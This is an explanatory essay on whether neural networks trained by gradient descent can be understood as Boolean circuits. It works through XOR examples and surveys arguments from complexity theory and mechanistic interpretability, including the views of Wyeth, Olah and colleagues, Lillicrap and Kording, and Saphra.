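# Do digital circuits explain neural networks trained by gradient descent?

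## Boolean circuits, neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A modern network gets its weights from a training procedure, almost always some form of gradient descent, which starts with random values and changes them gradually until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network may translate text or recognise faces, but the people who trained it have only a very long list of numbers as a record of how it does so.

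One way to understand a trained neural network's parameters is to describe the network as a circuit, a diagram of small operations that feed into one another, as an engineer would describe a pocket calculator. Researchers disagree about whether such a description explains the network, and whether it explains how gradient descent arrived at this network rather than another that fits the training examples equally well. Their arguments draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task needs, and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

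### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit, or digital circuit, is a network of logic gates with no loops. In Rao's *Turing Machines and Boolean Circuits* (2018), each gate takes at most two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly the time the computation would take if many gates could run at once.

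A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so complexity theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how fast their size grows with n. Growth is polynomial if the size stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Few functions have circuits this small, so knowing that a function has them is quite specific information about it. Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs a circuit of size about 2ⁿ/n, because there are far more functions than small circuits (recalled in He and Papakonstantinou, 2022, *Deep Neural Networks*). With 100 input bits, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ/n is about 10²⁸.

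### Artificial neurons

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. In the oldest version, the activation function is a threshold, so the neuron outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, give weights that make such a neuron act as a logic gate. With two inputs, both weights at 1 and a bias of −1, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 exceeds zero only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes AND. With the bias at 0, it computes OR.

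In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts proved that an expression in propositional logic can describe the behaviour of any loop-free net of threshold neurons, and showed how to build nets from such expressions. They kept the wiring fixed and replaced nets that learn with equivalent imaginary nets that do not. They warned that this formal equivalence did not explain how learning actually happens.

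A single threshold neuron cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. To give 0 on (0, 0), the neuron would need a bias b of at most zero. To give 1 when either input alone is 1, it would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b both above zero. Adding those two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero. The neuron would then give 1 on (1, 1), where XOR is 0. The essay *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* points out that XOR and its negation are the only two of the sixteen functions of two bits that a single threshold neuron cannot compute.

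### XOR in gates and in weights

XOR can be built from gates as (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂). This circuit has four gates, not counting the inputs, and depth three. On the input (1, 1), the OR gate and the inner AND gate both output 1, the NOT gate turns the inner AND gate's 1 into 0, and the final AND gate outputs 0. XOR is the smallest interesting case of parity, the function that outputs 1 if the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd and 0 otherwise. A chain of XORs computes the parity of n bits with 4(n − 1) gates.

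Two layers of threshold neurons can copy this circuit. An OR neuron and an AND neuron feed a third neuron with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, which fires when the OR neuron fires and the AND neuron does not. Modern networks seldom use thresholds, though, because a threshold is flat everywhere except at its jump, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. They commonly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

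Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, work through a ReLU network for XOR. It has two hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

All four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
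|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second hidden unit matches the inner AND gate exactly on these four inputs. The first counts the ones, so it differs from the OR gate on (1, 1), where it has the value 2, which no gate can output. The network gives the same answers as the four-gate circuit, but it computes XOR arithmetically, by counting the ones and then subtracting 2 if there are two of them.

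A small fixed number of ReLU units can replace any AND, OR or NOT gate, so every Boolean circuit has an equivalent ReLU network of proportional size (He and Papakonstantinou). In the other direction, the comparison depends on how size is measured. If weights can have unlimited precision, a designer can encode a function's full table of outputs in them, and about 2^(n/2) units then suffice for any function of n bits, far fewer than Shannon's bound allows for gates. This advantage disappears if the network's size includes the bits needed to write down its weights.

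### Gradient descent on the same network

Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote down the weights for XOR themselves. Gradient descent has to find them by reducing a single number, the loss. In their example the loss is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the output y and the correct answer t, averaged over the four inputs.

J = ¼ Σ (y − t)²

The gradient of the loss J is a list of slopes, one for each weight or bias. Each slope is the rate at which J changes as that weight or bias increases and the others stay fixed. An update multiplies each slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight or bias.

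Suppose all nine weights and biases have the values above except the weight from h₂ to the output, which is −1 instead of −2. The output is then h₁ − h₂, which is 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four inputs, so the network computes OR. It is wrong only on (1, 1), where it outputs 1 instead of 0, so the loss is ¼ × 1² = 0.25.

Since only (1, 1) has an error, only that input contributes to the slopes. For the weight from h₂ to the output, the slope is ¼ × 2 × (error) × h₂ = ¼ × 2 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. For the weight from h₁ it is twice that, because h₁ is 2. A weight further back acts on the output through a hidden unit, so its slope picks up the outgoing weight of that unit as a factor: for a weight from an input to h₂ it is ¼ × 2 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.5. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for working out all these products efficiently in a large network. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update looks like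 this:

| Weight or bias | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input to h₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Bias of h₁ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Each input to h₂ | 1 | −0.5 | 1.05 |
| Bias of h₂ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| h₁ to output | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| h₂ to output | −1 | 0.5 | −1.05 |
| Bias of output | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are now about −0.05, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.41, and the loss has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.10. An engineer with the circuit diagram would have fixed the network by changing one number. The update changed all nine, improving the output on (1, 1) but making the other three, which had been exactly right, less accurate. Still, if outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and the rest as 0, the network has gone from OR to XOR in a single step. Its hidden units have values of 0.90 and 0.10 on (0, 1), and 1.85 and 1.15 on (1, 1), so neither looks much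 like a gate any more.

This start was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Real training begins from small random weights, takes very many steps, and usually estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data, which is why it is called stochastic gradient descent. The final weights depend on the starting weights. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that gradient descent would usually not find whole-number weights as clean as theirs. Such weights aren't necessary. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weight coming out leaves the network's function unchanged, so infinitely many settings solve XOR perfectly.

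A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable by a given training method if that method finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computation. A function can be expressible without being learnable by a given method. According to the course chapter *Breaking Through*, researchers in 1969 could design a network for XOR by hand but had no broadly effective way to train networks with several layers.

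### Two meanings of "circuit"

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the word "circuit" in a different sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the graph of all a model's operations that contributes to a particular behaviour. The nodes can be whole components, such as the attention heads that move information from one word to another in a language model. They can also be features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its units' values. The edges show where information flows.

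Some researchers look for the smallest set of model components, called a circuit, that reproduces a given ability, such as comparing two numbers. They define the ability by a collection of test questions, and the circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on them. Others take a single question and trace which features led to the model's answer.

An interpretability circuit therefore differs from a Boolean circuit. Its values can be any real numbers rather than only 0 and 1. It usually covers one behaviour and part of the network, whereas a Boolean circuit specifies a whole function. A Boolean circuit either computes a given function or does not, but an interpretability circuit can be approximately right, because it may recover most of the model's performance.

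The two meanings of "circuit" are easy to confuse. In the XOR network, the unit h₂ and its connections form a good interpretability circuit for detecting that both inputs are 1, but the network is not digital, because the neighbouring unit takes the value 2. Similarly, a proof that some function has a small Boolean circuit does not show that a network trained on that function has parts corresponding to the gates. "The network contains a circuit for this task" can mean either that the circuit approximately describes some of the network's parts or that the network performs an exact computation on bits, and evidence for one claim may give almost no support to the other.

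### Four things to ask of an explanation

People who argue about circuits often want different things from an explanation, and they rank those things differently. There are at least four, and the XOR network is small enough to show how an explanation can provide some of them without the others.

We may want an explanation to predict a network's outputs on new inputs. The gate diagram predicts the XOR network's output on every pair of bits, but it can't predict the output on (0.5, 0.5), which is 1, because its gates take only bits. Networks that work on photographs or sound usually receive such in-between values.

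Researchers may also want a circuit to predict the effect of interventions, in which they change a value inside the network and observe the output. On the input (1, 1), forcing h₂ to zero makes the XOR network output 2, while forcing the corresponding AND gate to zero makes the four-gate circuit output 1. The circuit therefore mispredicts this intervention, even though it matches the network's output on all four inputs. Barez and colleagues treat interventions as the way to verify how a model produces a behaviour, since tests on outputs can establish only that it does. A proposed circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour and inner workings, including under interventions.

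A stricter requirement is identifiability, which means that the available evidence singles out one explanation. A second network, with hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and their sum as its output, also computes XOR on bits, but each of its hidden units detects that one particular input is on and the other off. The four outputs on bits are not enough to tell the two networks apart, but the input (0.5, 0.5) would distinguish them, because only the second network gives 0 there. McCulloch and Pitts already noted that an indefinite number of differently wired nets realise any given expression. Looking inside the network helps, but it does not guarantee an answer. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model's behaviour may be only one of several internal representations of the same concept.

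All of this concerns how the finished network works. An explanation of learning would also predict what other data or another training method would have produced. When the network in the worked example still computed OR, its loss would have been zero if the training data had lacked the input (1, 1), because OR and XOR agree on the other three inputs. Every slope would also have been zero, so gradient descent would have left the network computing OR. Predicting this requires knowing the starting weights, the data and the update rule, none of which appears in even a faithful diagram of the XOR network.

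## The view that a trained network is a digital circuit

Some researchers accept that training history matters for predicting what gradient descent will produce, but think it unnecessary for understanding the result. They regard a trained network as a digital circuit like any other, and gradient descent as only the way people found it. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, argues clearly for a strong version of this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability is Being Pursued for the Wrong Reasons*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was a leading language model. Wyeth writes on his profile that he holds such posts to a looser standard than his academic papers and that later discussion often changes his mind, so the post may not be his settled opinion.

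### Wyeth's argument

Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has been successful, but it needs enormous datasets. People commonly inferred from this that intelligence is mostly accumulated knowledge plus many local tricks, with no simple algorithm behind it. Wyeth responded that this inference confuses the training procedure with its product.

He starts from the claim that trained networks are circuits in the computer scientist's sense. Their weights have finite precision, and engineers can often reduce that precision with little loss of performance. He argues that if trained networks depended on finely graded values, lowering the precision should reduce performance more.

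The graded values matter during training because gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Wyeth therefore attributes the analogue character of neural networks to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, rather than to the trained network. He compares the optimizer to a blind sculptor who keeps pushing clay towards a better shape without knowing what he is making, and the end of training to firing the clay in a kiln.

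Wyeth therefore argues that we should not expect the trained network to resemble the optimizer. Gradient descent learns slowly, from a huge number of examples, and never becomes more efficient, but this doesn't imply that the network it produces is also slow or depends on brute repetition. He compares gradient descent to evolution, which is also slow and blind but produced some brains that can learn from a single example.

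A large network could still contain a simple algorithm. A Boolean circuit has no loops, so a program that repeats one step a hundred times becomes a circuit with a hundred copies of that step. Wyeth guesses that networks with hundreds or thousands of layers, and about as many neurons in each layer, are roughly as large as the circuit for a hundred-line Python script that runs for a hundred steps, though he would like to see a more careful calculation. He also points out that a task may have a small circuit for each input length even if no single efficient program handles all lengths. Finding a small circuit is therefore weaker evidence for a simple algorithm than it might appear.

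He advises studying particular trained networks, finding the parts that do inference or planning, and reverse-engineering those. He expects studying the optimizer to reveal little about the networks it produces, but this doesn't follow from the rest of his argument. He rightly warns that a product need not share its maker's properties, which leaves open how much the maker constrains the product. An optimizer could make some networks much more likely than others even if it doesn't share their properties.

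Deep learning mixes knowledge and inference in the same weights. Wyeth acknowledges that his thesis would probably be wrong if this mixing is essential to deep learning's success, because there would then be no separate inference algorithm to extract.

### Turning circuits into networks and back

The mathematical support for the digital view comes from theorems that translate between the two kinds of object. To turn a circuit into a network, He and Papakonstantinou replace each gate with a few ReLU units. NOT x is simply 1 − x. For the other gates they add up the input bits to get a sum s and compare it with a whole number c. On whole numbers, their comparison comes down to this:

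[s ≥ c] = ReLU(s − c + 1) − ReLU(s − c)

The left side is 1 if s is at least c and 0 otherwise. Both terms on the right are zero when s is below c, and they differ by exactly 1 when s is c or more. An OR gate is [s ≥ 1], and an AND gate with n inputs is [s ≥ n]. A circuit of polynomial size therefore becomes a network of polynomial size.

This translation helps explain the XOR network of Goodfellow and his co-authors, which has the hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The formula gives h₂ for the AND gate and h₁ − h₂ for the OR gate, so the OR gate is the difference between two units rather than a single unit. XOR is OR minus AND, so it equals (h₁ − h₂) − h₂ = h₁ − 2h₂, which is the network's output.

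It also changes the result of the earlier test on the input (1, 1), where setting h₂ to zero did not have the same effect as setting the AND gate to zero. Since h₂ contributes to both gates, that intervention also changed the OR gate. Switching off the AND gate alone requires changing h₁ from 2 to 1 and h₂ from 1 to 0, which keeps h₁ − h₂ at 1. The network then outputs 1, as the circuit predicts.

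Converting a network to a circuit requires limited precision. Suppose every weight and value in the network has at most b bits. Multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes a number of gates proportional to b², and adding them takes a number proportional to b. A ReLU only requires checking the sign and replacing negative numbers with zero. A network with E connections therefore becomes a circuit with on the order of E × b² gates, which is polynomial if E and b both are.

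He and Papakonstantinou prove that limiting the weights alone keeps the numbers in the network from growing too large, even though each layer multiplies them again. If a full description of the network takes T bits, no unit's value exceeds Tᵀ × 2^(T²), a number of roughly T² bits, and the denominators of any fractions stay short as well. They then consider families of networks, with one network for each input length, that a single polynomial-time program can print out. These families solve exactly the yes-or-no problems in the class P, which are the ones that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time, and so do families of Boolean circuits under the same condition.

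The match no longer holds if weights can have unlimited precision, but He and Papakonstantinou do not know of any learning algorithm that exploits this, and they leave open whether one exists.

The theorems are not enough to support the digital view. They concern inputs made of bits, and they treat two sizes as equivalent even if one is the cube of the other. They show which functions a network can express, but not which ones it can learn. The circuit produced by the translation also does little to explain the network, because most of its gates carry out steps of long multiplication.

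### Whether the claim is trivial

A sceptic can go further and point out that any program that runs on a digital computer for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a Boolean circuit, because the computer consists of logic gates. This is as true of a weather simulation or a word processor as of a neural network. If "trained networks are Boolean circuits" means only this, it is true but explains nothing about networks in particular.

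The XOR network has six multiplications, four on the inputs to the hidden units and two on their outputs. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 300 gates, so a chip with general-purpose multipliers would use about 1,800 gates for the multiplications alone, even though four gates can compute XOR. Listing those 1,800 gates would be a poor way to explain how the network computes XOR.

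Defenders of the digital view can reply that they mean the four-gate circuit. They are making the nontrivial claim that a trained network implements a much smaller circuit at a higher level of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks and places the matrix multiplications and the chips at the level of machinery, about which researchers already know essentially everything. Since researchers still do not understand the networks, a circuit at that level cannot be the missing explanation, and a useful circuit has to describe the algorithm instead.

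The claim that a network with billions of weights has an equivalent circuit of a few million gates could be false, since few functions have small circuits. It implies that the network's function has a great deal of regularity that isn't visible in the list of weights.

Wyeth's post only partly supports this stronger claim. Coarser weights shrink the circuit but leave it large. The number of gates needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 reduces it by a factor of about sixteen, but a network with billions of weights still needs billions of gates. His better argument is pruning, in which engineers delete connections and find a smaller working network inside the original. He also suggests that symmetries might reduce the circuit further, but he doesn't show a small circuit for any real network. His opening premise is close to the trivial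 claim, while his hope of extracting simple algorithms for inference depends on the stronger one.

A small circuit might also fail to explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that compressing a file into a zip archive makes it shorter without obviously making it easier to understand. A small circuit could also reach the network's outputs by quite different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its intermediate values to closely match the network's at each layer, over some stated range of inputs. The four-gate diagram of XOR comes much closer to explanatory faithfulness if researchers let its OR gate correspond to h₁ − h₂ instead of a single unit. They need some freedom of this kind, but with too much they could match almost any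 circuit to almost any network.

### Circuits made of features

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early attempt to find higher-level circuits in a real network. They had spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons, and took their examples mainly from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, the weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. These claims don't require the network's values to be bits, so their position is milder than Wyeth's.

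The most thorough example from Olah and colleagues is a family of curve detectors, units that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. Each gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When the researchers plotted the weights between a simple detector and a full one with the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve. The full detector adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along the curve it responds to, and simple detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The researchers then set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the units behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that they understood the main algorithm, although the trained network also had many smaller weights whose role they could not explain.

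Some circuits in InceptionV1 look more like logic. The network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways that inhibit each other, and later units respond to a head facing either way. This response is an OR over the two cases, though the inhibition makes it partly resemble XOR. Olah and colleagues also report circuits that compute AND, OR or XOR over visual features.

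Even so, the detectors' responses are graded. As the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one detector's response faded gradually while its neighbour's grew. A gate diagram would have to replace this gradual change with a sudden switch, and would omit any use later layers make of the intermediate values.

Features and neurons also don't always match one to one. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another neuron detects cars from windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it lets the network store more features than it has neurons, and that it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition makes circuits harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings,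 the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Researchers then have to look for features in combinations of neurons, as with the OR gate in the XOR network.

A handful of circuits, mostly from one vision model, could not show that whole networks can be broken down into circuits, and opinion has since been divided. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading interpretability method, which tries to separate overlapping features. A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The article itself is sceptical and argues that the field was founded on a flawed assumption that people can understand a complex system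 by starting from its smallest parts.

### Whether people can understand the circuits

Wyeth also doubts, for reasons from complexity theory, that there can be a general method for understanding trained networks. A circuit lower bound is a proof that no circuit below a certain size computes a given function. Arora and Barak's textbook calls such bounds complexity theory's Waterloo. When Wyeth wrote, he knew of no proof, after decades of attempts, that any specific problem needs general circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the size of the input. (Shannon's counting argument shows that some functions need large circuits but does not identify one.) He concludes that either people are terrible at proving things about circuits or many problems have excellent circuits that nobody has found. He suspects both are true, and either would make it harder to decipher the circuits in trained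 networks, since gradient descent was not optimizing for legibility.

He adds that circuits are as rich as arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. On bits, AND is multiplication, XOR is addition and NOT x is 1 + x, so every circuit is a calculation in this arithmetic. A method for understanding all circuits would have to cover all such calculations.

The missing lower bounds are less relevant than they look. A lower bound is a claim about every small circuit, whereas an interpretability researcher has one particular circuit and can run and alter it. Wyeth also says that understanding arbitrary circuits sounds like an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm can solve. This is too strong for questions about the outputs of a finite circuit, because an algorithm can answer them by trying all 2ⁿ settings of the circuit's n input bits.

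The obstacle is computation time, since even deciding whether a given circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method does this for every circuit, which supports Wyeth's doubts about a general method. But the result applies to the hardest circuits, and the ones that gradient descent produces may be much easier.

Wyeth sees no reason to expect this. He says people call all trained networks "deep learning" because the same training algorithm produced them, but each network might use its own fantastically complex circuits. A commenter replied that networks trained on similar data would probably use similar algorithms. Even where the algorithms differed, the commenter expected modular structures with recurring motifs, like those evolution produces, but admitted to having no coherent plan for using them.

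Olah and colleagues had already described motifs of this sort, such as the union over cases in the dog-head circuit and the way a curve detector's weights rotate with the angle it detects. They thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. They called their evidence that features recur across networks anecdotal, and it covered a couple of low-level features in several vision models. If recurrence is rare, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models, which is close to what Wyeth recommends. If it is common, his advice to ignore training looks weaker, because similar circuits in different networks would need a common cause, such as the data, the architecture or gradient descent.

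Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more general reason for hope. A network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, so its internal structure should be compressible, unlike that of a random circuit. They also propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, if an intelligence contains implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within "some explanatory complexity class", people can understand everything important for its behaviour. In its weak form, people can understand most of it.

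Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, offer no arguments for it, and leave the complexity class for others to define. The principle would fail if networks depended heavily on what they call alien concepts, which people could not grasp even with good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true. Even the strong form might be of little practical help, since it assumes people have enough time, good explanations and whatever memory aids and other tools they need.

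Wyeth's programme could succeed even if the weak principle were false. He wants to extract useful algorithms from particular networks and says that researchers need not understand everything else in them. Deciphering the part of a network that makes plans would be enough for him, but if people could never decipher most of the rest, the weak principle would be false.

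## The view that explanation must start from training

Wyeth expected to learn little about trained networks by studying the procedure that trains them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had already reached almost the opposite conclusion in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They thought researchers understood the training procedure well but might never understand the trained network in the same way.

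### Short code and long lists of weights

Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and students on a deep learning course can understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

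Lillicrap and Kording argue that some tasks have no short solution. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. Any short list of rules leaves out a lot that would help a player improve, and writers of instruction books have largely failed to distil the game. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect a network that plays Go well to be about as complicated as the game.

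They think object recognition is similar. Adults know that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a learner has to get them from the world. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object and many such facts about each. Engineers who tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not easily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed networks were no easier to interpret.

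Lillicrap and Kording divide the description of a network into principles and incompressible data. The principles are the architecture, the loss function, the learning rule and the optimization method, which fit into a few equations. They consider the principles more useful than the weights because someone who knew the principles could change the task or the architecture and train another network. Someone who was given a trained ImageNet network but knew nothing about learning could do little with it except classify more images.

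Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard for understanding the trained network itself. It would require an intermediate language in which programmers could write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training it. They knew of no such language for a whole network, but allowed that one might exist. Olah and colleagues met this standard on a very small scale when they set the weights of their curve detectors by hand.

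### Whether a short description explains

The recipe is short only if we leave out the data. The same hundred lines of code would produce a very different network from X-rays than from holiday photographs, so the code alone can't explain why a network recognises balloons. Lindsay (2020) discusses Lillicrap and Kording's approach in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, and asks whether scientists will have to include all of ImageNet in their account of vision. A million colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 150 gigabytes uncompressed, while 50 million weights of four bytes each take up 0.2 gigabytes. The full recipe can therefore be hundreds of times larger than the network it is supposed to explain. Lindsay hopes that researchers can find a set of statistics to replace the images.

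Even a rule that is short and complete may explain only some of its consequences. The philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give an example from population biology:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Ten steps of this rule take 0.51 to about 0.530 and 0.52 to about 0.996. The formula makes it easy to see why a value that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, but even someone who understands it perfectly would not guess either result without doing the arithmetic. Similarly, a training recipe could explain what all the networks it produces have in common without making any one of them easy to understand.

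The other half of the argument, that trained networks have no simpler description, also looks less secure than it did in 2019. Lindsay points to "lottery ticket" training, which can produce networks that work as well as the originals with a fraction of the weights, and to a study in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in large language models have one central concept. His preliminary estimate for the model Qwen3-32B was that roughly 90% of the units he counted had one main function, often with minor related ones. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but doesn't think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability.

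Even if Cammarata is right, a catalogue of all those neurons would be far too long for Lillicrap and Kording, who think understanding requires a compact explanation. This requirement seems too strict. A dictionary is long and full of arbitrary facts, but people can use it because each entry is clear and easy to find.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger when the question is what would have made the network different. Lindsay describes image classifiers that relied too much on texture and too little on shape. Researchers reduced this tendency by training on images that kept the shapes but varied the textures. Nobody could have predicted the effect of that training from a diagram of the original classifier alone.

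### How a component works and how it came about

Lillicrap and Kording turn to training because trained networks are hard to describe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, gives a reason that would apply even if the networks were easy to describe. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she argues that researchers who don't know how a system developed struggle to tell a useful analysis of it from a pleasing story.

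She takes the idea from biology, where explaining how a trait works is different from explaining how it came about. For centuries Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to host a guest. The bird fed the cuckoo chick even more eagerly than its own, which fitted the story. One could even study which sights and sounds make the bird bring food and still believe it. The story becomes implausible once we ask how cuckoos came to lay eggs in other birds' nests, because the answer is that they benefit at the host's expense.

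In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that most interpretability researchers are trying to find out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Suppose researchers find a neuron that activates before a language model writes French, and that increasing its activation produces more French. They would then know something about how the model works, but not why it has such a neuron or whether a similar model would have one.

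The neuron might also matter less than it seems. Saphra suggests several possibilities that evolutionary biologists would consider. A component may be a vestige that was useful early in training and has since lost its function, like the human tailbone. It may be a side effect that never had a function. Or it may have been a necessary step towards something else, as sensitivity to light had to come before a complex eye.

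Her main example is the neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though the neurons look essential. This shows that a network can do without them, but not quite that a network which has them makes no use of them, since the altered network may have learned another method. Lindsay reports more direct evidence from trained networks, where a unit's selectivity is not strongly related to how much removing it harms performance.

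An obvious response is that interventions on the finished network can already separate working parts from vestiges. If removing a component never changes anything, it has no present function, whatever its history. Saphra replies that real interventions are seldom so clear. Researchers can usually change only certain units, and may miss how these interact with others. They may also push the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it behaves erratically. Switching off a neuron might ruin a model's French only because the neuron is strongly connected to the parts that handle French. Similarly, setting h₂ to zero in the XOR network disturbed the OR gate as well as the AND gate.

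A record of training can help when such tests are ambiguous. Some researchers claim that language models represent grammar hierarchically, on the evidence that words close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar internal representations. Saphra points out that word frequency could produce the same pattern, since words like "football" and "match" are linked grammatically but also often occur together. She finds the hierarchical explanation more convincing for some models because they encode mostly local information early in training, and learn longer-range connections more easily when they can build these from short, familiar phrases.

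She faced a similar ambiguity in her own work. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random starts and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that performed differently on new kinds of data. The worse cluster might have contained only slower runs that would eventually join the better one. They examined several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and found that the networks most central to a cluster became more strongly attached to it over time, though some other networks did move to a better cluster.

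In these examples, Saphra uses evidence from training mainly to settle questions about finished networks. Barez and colleagues distinguish this use from research that tries to explain learning itself. Her approach requires only a modest change of practice, since she proposes in The Gradient that researchers repeat whatever analysis they are doing on several checkpoints. She accepts that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of a certain property, require no evidence from training. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions, because watching training alone may not reveal what caused a change.

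### Where the analogy with evolution fails

Saphra acknowledges that stochastic gradient descent is not literally evolution. Evolution works on populations, in which mutations occur whether or not they are useful and more successful organisms leave more offspring. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, and it calculates which way to change every weight. In this respect training is more like the growth and learning of one animal. Lillicrap and Kording make this comparison when they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work.

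An organ that an animal no longer needs can still use energy, so natural selection may gradually reduce it. But if a hidden unit no longer affects the loss, and small changes to its weights don't affect it either, the gradients for those weights are zero and plain gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Engineers often add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and can eventually remove such a unit. How common vestiges are in neural networks may therefore depend on details of the training method that have no close counterpart in biology.

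Historical evidence is also much better for networks. Biologists have to reconstruct most of evolution from fossils and living species, whereas engineers can save a network's weights at every step and rerun the training with one thing changed. However, Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share these checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get to see several training runs of a large model.

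### Learning mechanics

A theory of training requires more than a record of it. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, propose three increasingly difficult tests of progress towards a theory. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, correct a training run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. But they add that someone could pass these tests without understanding anything, by fitting a curve to earlier runs or trying recipes until one worked. This objection also counts against Lillicrap and Kording's suggestion that a recipe provides understanding if it lets us make useful variants.

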